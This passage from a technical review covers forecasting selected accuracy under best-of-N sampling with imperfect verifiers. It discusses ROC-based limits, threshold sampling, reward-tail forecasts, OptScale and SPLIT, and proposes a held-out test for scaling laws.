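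### Why small budgets do not reveal the limit

Suppose that p = 0.3 and a verifier gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a low score to the rest. Then L = 0.8/0.2 = 4, and if ties are broken at random, accuracy approaches 63% as N grows.

Now suppose that two other verifiers single out a few of the high-scored answers, making up 4% of all correct answers and 1% of all wrong ones, and rank them above everything else. Together these are 1.9% of the model's answers. One verifier puts the correct ones first and the other puts the wrong ones first:

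| N | Original verifier | Correct answers at the very top | Wrong answers at the very top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 79.4% | 44.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

At N = 10, the accuracies of the three verifiers differ by less than a percentage point, but as N grows they approach 63%, 100% and 0%. Dorner and colleagues prove that similar verifiers exist for any verifier whose limit is below 100%, any budget and any margin of error. Two other verifiers can match its accuracy to within that margin at every N up to the budget, yet approach 0% and 100% as N grows further.

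Assuming a concave ROC curve, one that never bends upward, removes only half of the uncertainty. Concavity means that a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct. Accuracy then cannot fall as N grows, so the last measured value is a lower bound. But there is still no upper bound below 100%. For concave curves made of straight segments, the error has the form

1 − selected accuracy = (1 − p) Σ w_i x_i^(N−1)

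where the weights w_i are positive and add up to 1, and each x_i is at most 1. A term with x = 1 is a permanent error, while a term with x = 0.999 eventually disappears. For the original verifier above, the error is 0.7 × (0.53 + 0.47 × 0.62^(N−1)). Multiplying the constant 0.53 by 0.999^(N−1) gives another possible verifier with a concave curve. Its accuracy is 63.0% at N = 10, almost the same as before, but 86% at N = 1,000 and nearly 100% at N = 10,000.

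Forecasting accuracy at larger budgets therefore requires some assumption about the scores, in addition to the accuracy curve. Forecasts may still be accurate in practice, because a real verifier may behave much the same at the top of its score range as it does slightly lower down. This limitation doesn't affect the subset estimator, which only measures accuracy at N up to M.

The theorem is about a single problem, but averaging over a benchmark does not remove the difficulty, because the same reordering of the top scores could occur on every problem. Dorner and colleagues leave open whether realistic assumptions about the mix of problems would make forecasts possible.

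Their experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and as judges that scored answers from 0 to 10. They collected 1,000 answers to each of a small set of questions, estimated the ROC curves, and compared the formulas with simulated selection. The two matched closely, with errors below one percentage point on a question they examined in detail. Because the same answers supplied both the curves and the simulations, this confirms the formulas but is little evidence that they can forecast accuracy at larger budgets. On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 but different accuracy at larger N.

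A similar separation appeared on the whole GSM8K test set. With answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges gave the same accuracy at small budgets, but the larger judge gave noticeably higher accuracy at larger budgets. A comparison at small budgets alone would have shown no reason to choose the larger judge.

### Best-of-N against sampling to a threshold

A user can also draw answers one at a time and return the first whose score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold takes more samples on average. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if the ROC curve is concave, this method is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples.

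It does better than a fixed batch because it stops early when a good answer comes early, and saves the remaining samples for runs that need more. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.1, it takes ten samples on average and always succeeds, while a fixed batch of ten contains a correct answer 65% of the time. With the original verifier in the example above, returning the first high-scored answer gives 63.2% accuracy with an average of 2.6 samples. Best-of-N reaches only 50% with three samples and needs ten to reach 62.7%.

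Threshold sampling and best-of-N approach the same accuracy limit as the budget grows, but threshold sampling gets close to it with less compute. As with best-of-N, its accuracy at larger budgets is hard to predict, because accuracy at a strict threshold depends on a part of the ROC curve that lenient thresholds do not cover.

On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, Dorner and colleagues stopped threshold sampling after 25 attempts and counted a question as wrong if no answer had passed. Threshold sampling was still more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but the difference disappeared at larger ones. Two practical advantages of best-of-N are that the number of samples is fixed in advance and that all of them can be generated at the same time.

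### Forecasting the highest reward

If the upper tail of the scores follows a known distribution, a few samples may be enough to estimate it. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the highest rewards follow the tail of a normal distribution, and make almost no assumption about the rest. Their forecast has four steps:

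1. Draw m answers and keep the highest-scored fraction, for example the top tenth.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in this group.
3. Find the normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, whose own top tenth has that mean and standard deviation.
4. Predict the highest reward among N answers as μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

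For the top tenth, σ is the group's standard deviation divided by 0.411, and μ is the group's mean minus 1.755σ. If the group has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 0.82, σ is about 2 and μ is about 5. Since E(100) is 2.51 and E(1,000) is 3.24, the predicted highest reward is 10.0 at N = 100 and 11.5 at N = 1,000.

The effect of an error in σ on the forecast grows in proportion to E(N), which rises very slowly. Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail is normal as assumed, the forecast's error is at most of order √(log N / m), apart from a term that vanishes quickly as N grows. In that case, increasing N from 100 to 1,000 adds little error.

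The evidence for that comes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering AIME 2024 problems. In two examples with 5,000 rewards each, a normal curve fitted to all the rewards had R² values of 0.985 and 0.971, while a truncated normal curve fitted to the top fifth had values of 0.996 and 0.999. Nine further examples looked similar. These fits are good, but they cover only one small model, and a high R² over the top fifth mostly reflects rewards well below the maximum.

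Li and colleagues use the forecasts to guide a search. The search generates K different openings of 100 tokens, completes each one m times, and predicts the highest reward each opening would give with the full budget. It then spends the remaining samples on the most promising opening. With a budget of 1,000, the search used eight openings with 65 completions each, leaving 480 samples for the chosen one.

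With the small Llama model, the highest rewards on the 30 AIME 2024 problems added up to 120.2 for the search and 92.9 for best-of-N at the same budget. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1. In a test on the Llama model with 500 samples, choosing the opening by its predicted maximum gave 91.2, and choosing it by its average reward gave 61.5.

The search therefore found higher rewards, but this does not show that the forecasts were accurate, since the search only needs them to rank the openings. The forecasts may well have been noisy, because with the settings in the experiments, the algorithm as written estimates μ and σ from only two to seven rewards per opening.

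These results also do not show that more answers were correct, because the experiments measured only reward. The expected highest reward rises with N for every reward model, even one that assigns scores at random. A tail fit could therefore predict the rising scores perfectly while accuracy stayed at p. Forecasting accuracy requires fitting separate tails for correct and wrong answers, which requires labelled samples. Li and colleagues leave the errors of reward models to future work.

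### Estimating how many samples are enough

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, turn the question around and ask how many samples it takes to obtain a given score. Let G be the share of the model's answers to a question that score below the target. All N samples fall short with probability G^N, so reaching the target with confidence c requires

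N ≥ log(1 − c) / log G

A 90% chance that at least one answer reaches the target requires 4 samples if half of the answers reach it, 22 if a tenth do, and 230 if one in a hundred does. A small error in the estimated upper tail can therefore change the required number of samples tenfold.

OptScale, a method by Wang and colleagues, assumes that the scores on a question follow a normal distribution truncated to the range from 0 to 1. A fine-tuned language model first predicts the distribution's mean and standard deviation from the question. OptScale then updates both using the scores of the first 3 to 10 answers and calculates when to stop sampling. The assumed distribution fitted the scores on most of the ten questions shown in the paper, but fitted poorly when the scores had several peaks or one very narrow peak.

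With a maximum of 60 samples and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the generator, the results were:

| | Best-of-60 | OptScale | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 68% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 93.7% | 58% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 73.3% | 54% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 40% |
| AMC | 95.0% | 95.0% | 67% |

Accuracy was essentially the same, with a difference of only one problem on AIME 2024. The savings were substantial for this model but much smaller for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at 39% on GSM8K, 9% on MATH-500 and about 1% or less on the other benchmarks. Probably few of the weaker model's answers came near the target score, so the calculated N would often have exceeded 60.

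The target matters more than the confidence level. On GSM8K with the Llama model, raising the target from 0.80 to 0.99 multiplied token use by 2.5, while accuracy levelled off. Wang and colleagues recommend a target of about 0.95.

OptScale's confidence level is also the probability of finding an answer that reaches a target score, not of finding a correct one. A 90% chance of finding an answer that scores 0.95 is of little use on a question where wrong answers also score 0.95. In two of the published case studies, OptScale stopped at 22 and 14 samples with the correct answer, while best-of-60 chose a wrong one. Stopping early helped because the verifier overrated a later answer, which the formula for N doesn't account for. The experiments also omit an important baseline, which is to stop at the first answer that scores above the target. The theorem on threshold sampling suggests that this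 baseline would be hard to beat, except on questions where almost no answer reaches the target.

### Forecasting correctness

SPLIT, the method from the previous section that divides a budget using a labelled pilot, also predicts selected accuracy directly. Iyengar compared its forecasts with an exponentiated power law fitted to selected accuracy in the same pilot. Each forecast covered every N from the pilot size up to a maximum, and separate samples supplied the true values. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

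| Setting | Quantity | Largest N | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | Selected accuracy | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | Selected accuracy | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| HumanEval, original tests | Selected accuracy | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, score threshold | Selected accuracy | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest score | Selected accuracy | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
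| MATH and CodeContests | Coverage | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 175 different agents | Coverage | 25 to 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Modelling the verifier helped most when false positives made accuracy level off, because the power law kept predicting growth. The largest gain with a simulated verifier is the least surprising, since the simulation drew its error rates from the kind of distribution that SPLIT assumes. With real unit tests, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Treating a coverage forecast as an accuracy forecast, which assumes a perfect verifier, gave much larger errors of 6 to 24 points on real verifiers.

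The power law was also a weak baseline because it always approaches 100% and so cannot represent a ceiling. Levi's formula for coverage includes a ceiling parameter, and fitting a similar curve to selected accuracy might have narrowed the gap without modeling the verifier.

SPLIT has several versions, and the table uses the one Iyengar considered best justified for each setting. On SWE-bench with a threshold, assuming the same verifier error rates on every issue would have doubled the prediction error to 5.4 points. Using the pilot to choose between the two main versions gave prediction errors of 2.4 points on CodeContests, 1.7 on HumanEval and 3.5 on SWE-bench, all still below the power law's.

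Predicting coverage alone doesn't require modeling a verifier, and the two methods performed about equally well at it. But when the pilot was small and consisted of the oldest of the 175 agents, every method badly underestimated coverage because the later agents were much stronger.

SPLIT predicted the accuracy of the highest-scored answer less well than the power law did because, as in the ROC theory, this accuracy depends on the extreme upper tails of the scores. From a pilot of six attempts per issue, SPLIT's forecast at N = 16 was 2.4 points too high. Replacing the measured tails with normal ones made it 7.4 points too low. Changing the assumed tail therefore moved the forecast by almost ten points, even though N was less than three times the pilot size.

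### A test for a proposed law

Because a good fit at small N is compatible with almost any later behaviour, a proposed law for selected accuracy should have to predict results that played no part in fitting it. Suppose an experimenter has 200 problems with 1,000 scored and labelled samples each. A suitable test would be:

1. Fit the law to 50 samples per problem, using budgets up to N = 50.
2. Predict selected accuracy at larger budgets, such as N = 100 and N = 200, and measure it with the other 950 samples.
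3. Give rival formulas the same 50 samples. They should include a curve with a ceiling, a curve that can fall, and the simple forecast that accuracy stays at its last measured value.
4. Resample whole problems with replacement, repeat every fit, and calculate an interval for the difference between the formulas' errors.
5. Report the range of N used for fitting, the range predicted, and the generator, verifier and selection rule.

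The withheld samples should greatly outnumber the largest N in the test, because the subset estimate is unreliable when N is close to M.

Iyengar follows most of this procedure but calculates the intervals by resampling combinations of model, pilot and random seed. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty that comes from the benchmark's particular selection of problems.

An experimenter who also wants to predict the score of the chosen answer should test that forecast separately, because a law can predict the score well and accuracy badly. A law that passes a test at N = 200 has support up to N = 200 for that generator and verifier. Using it at N = 10,000 would also mean assuming something about the top 1 in 10,000 answers, and 50 samples per problem are too few to check that assumption.
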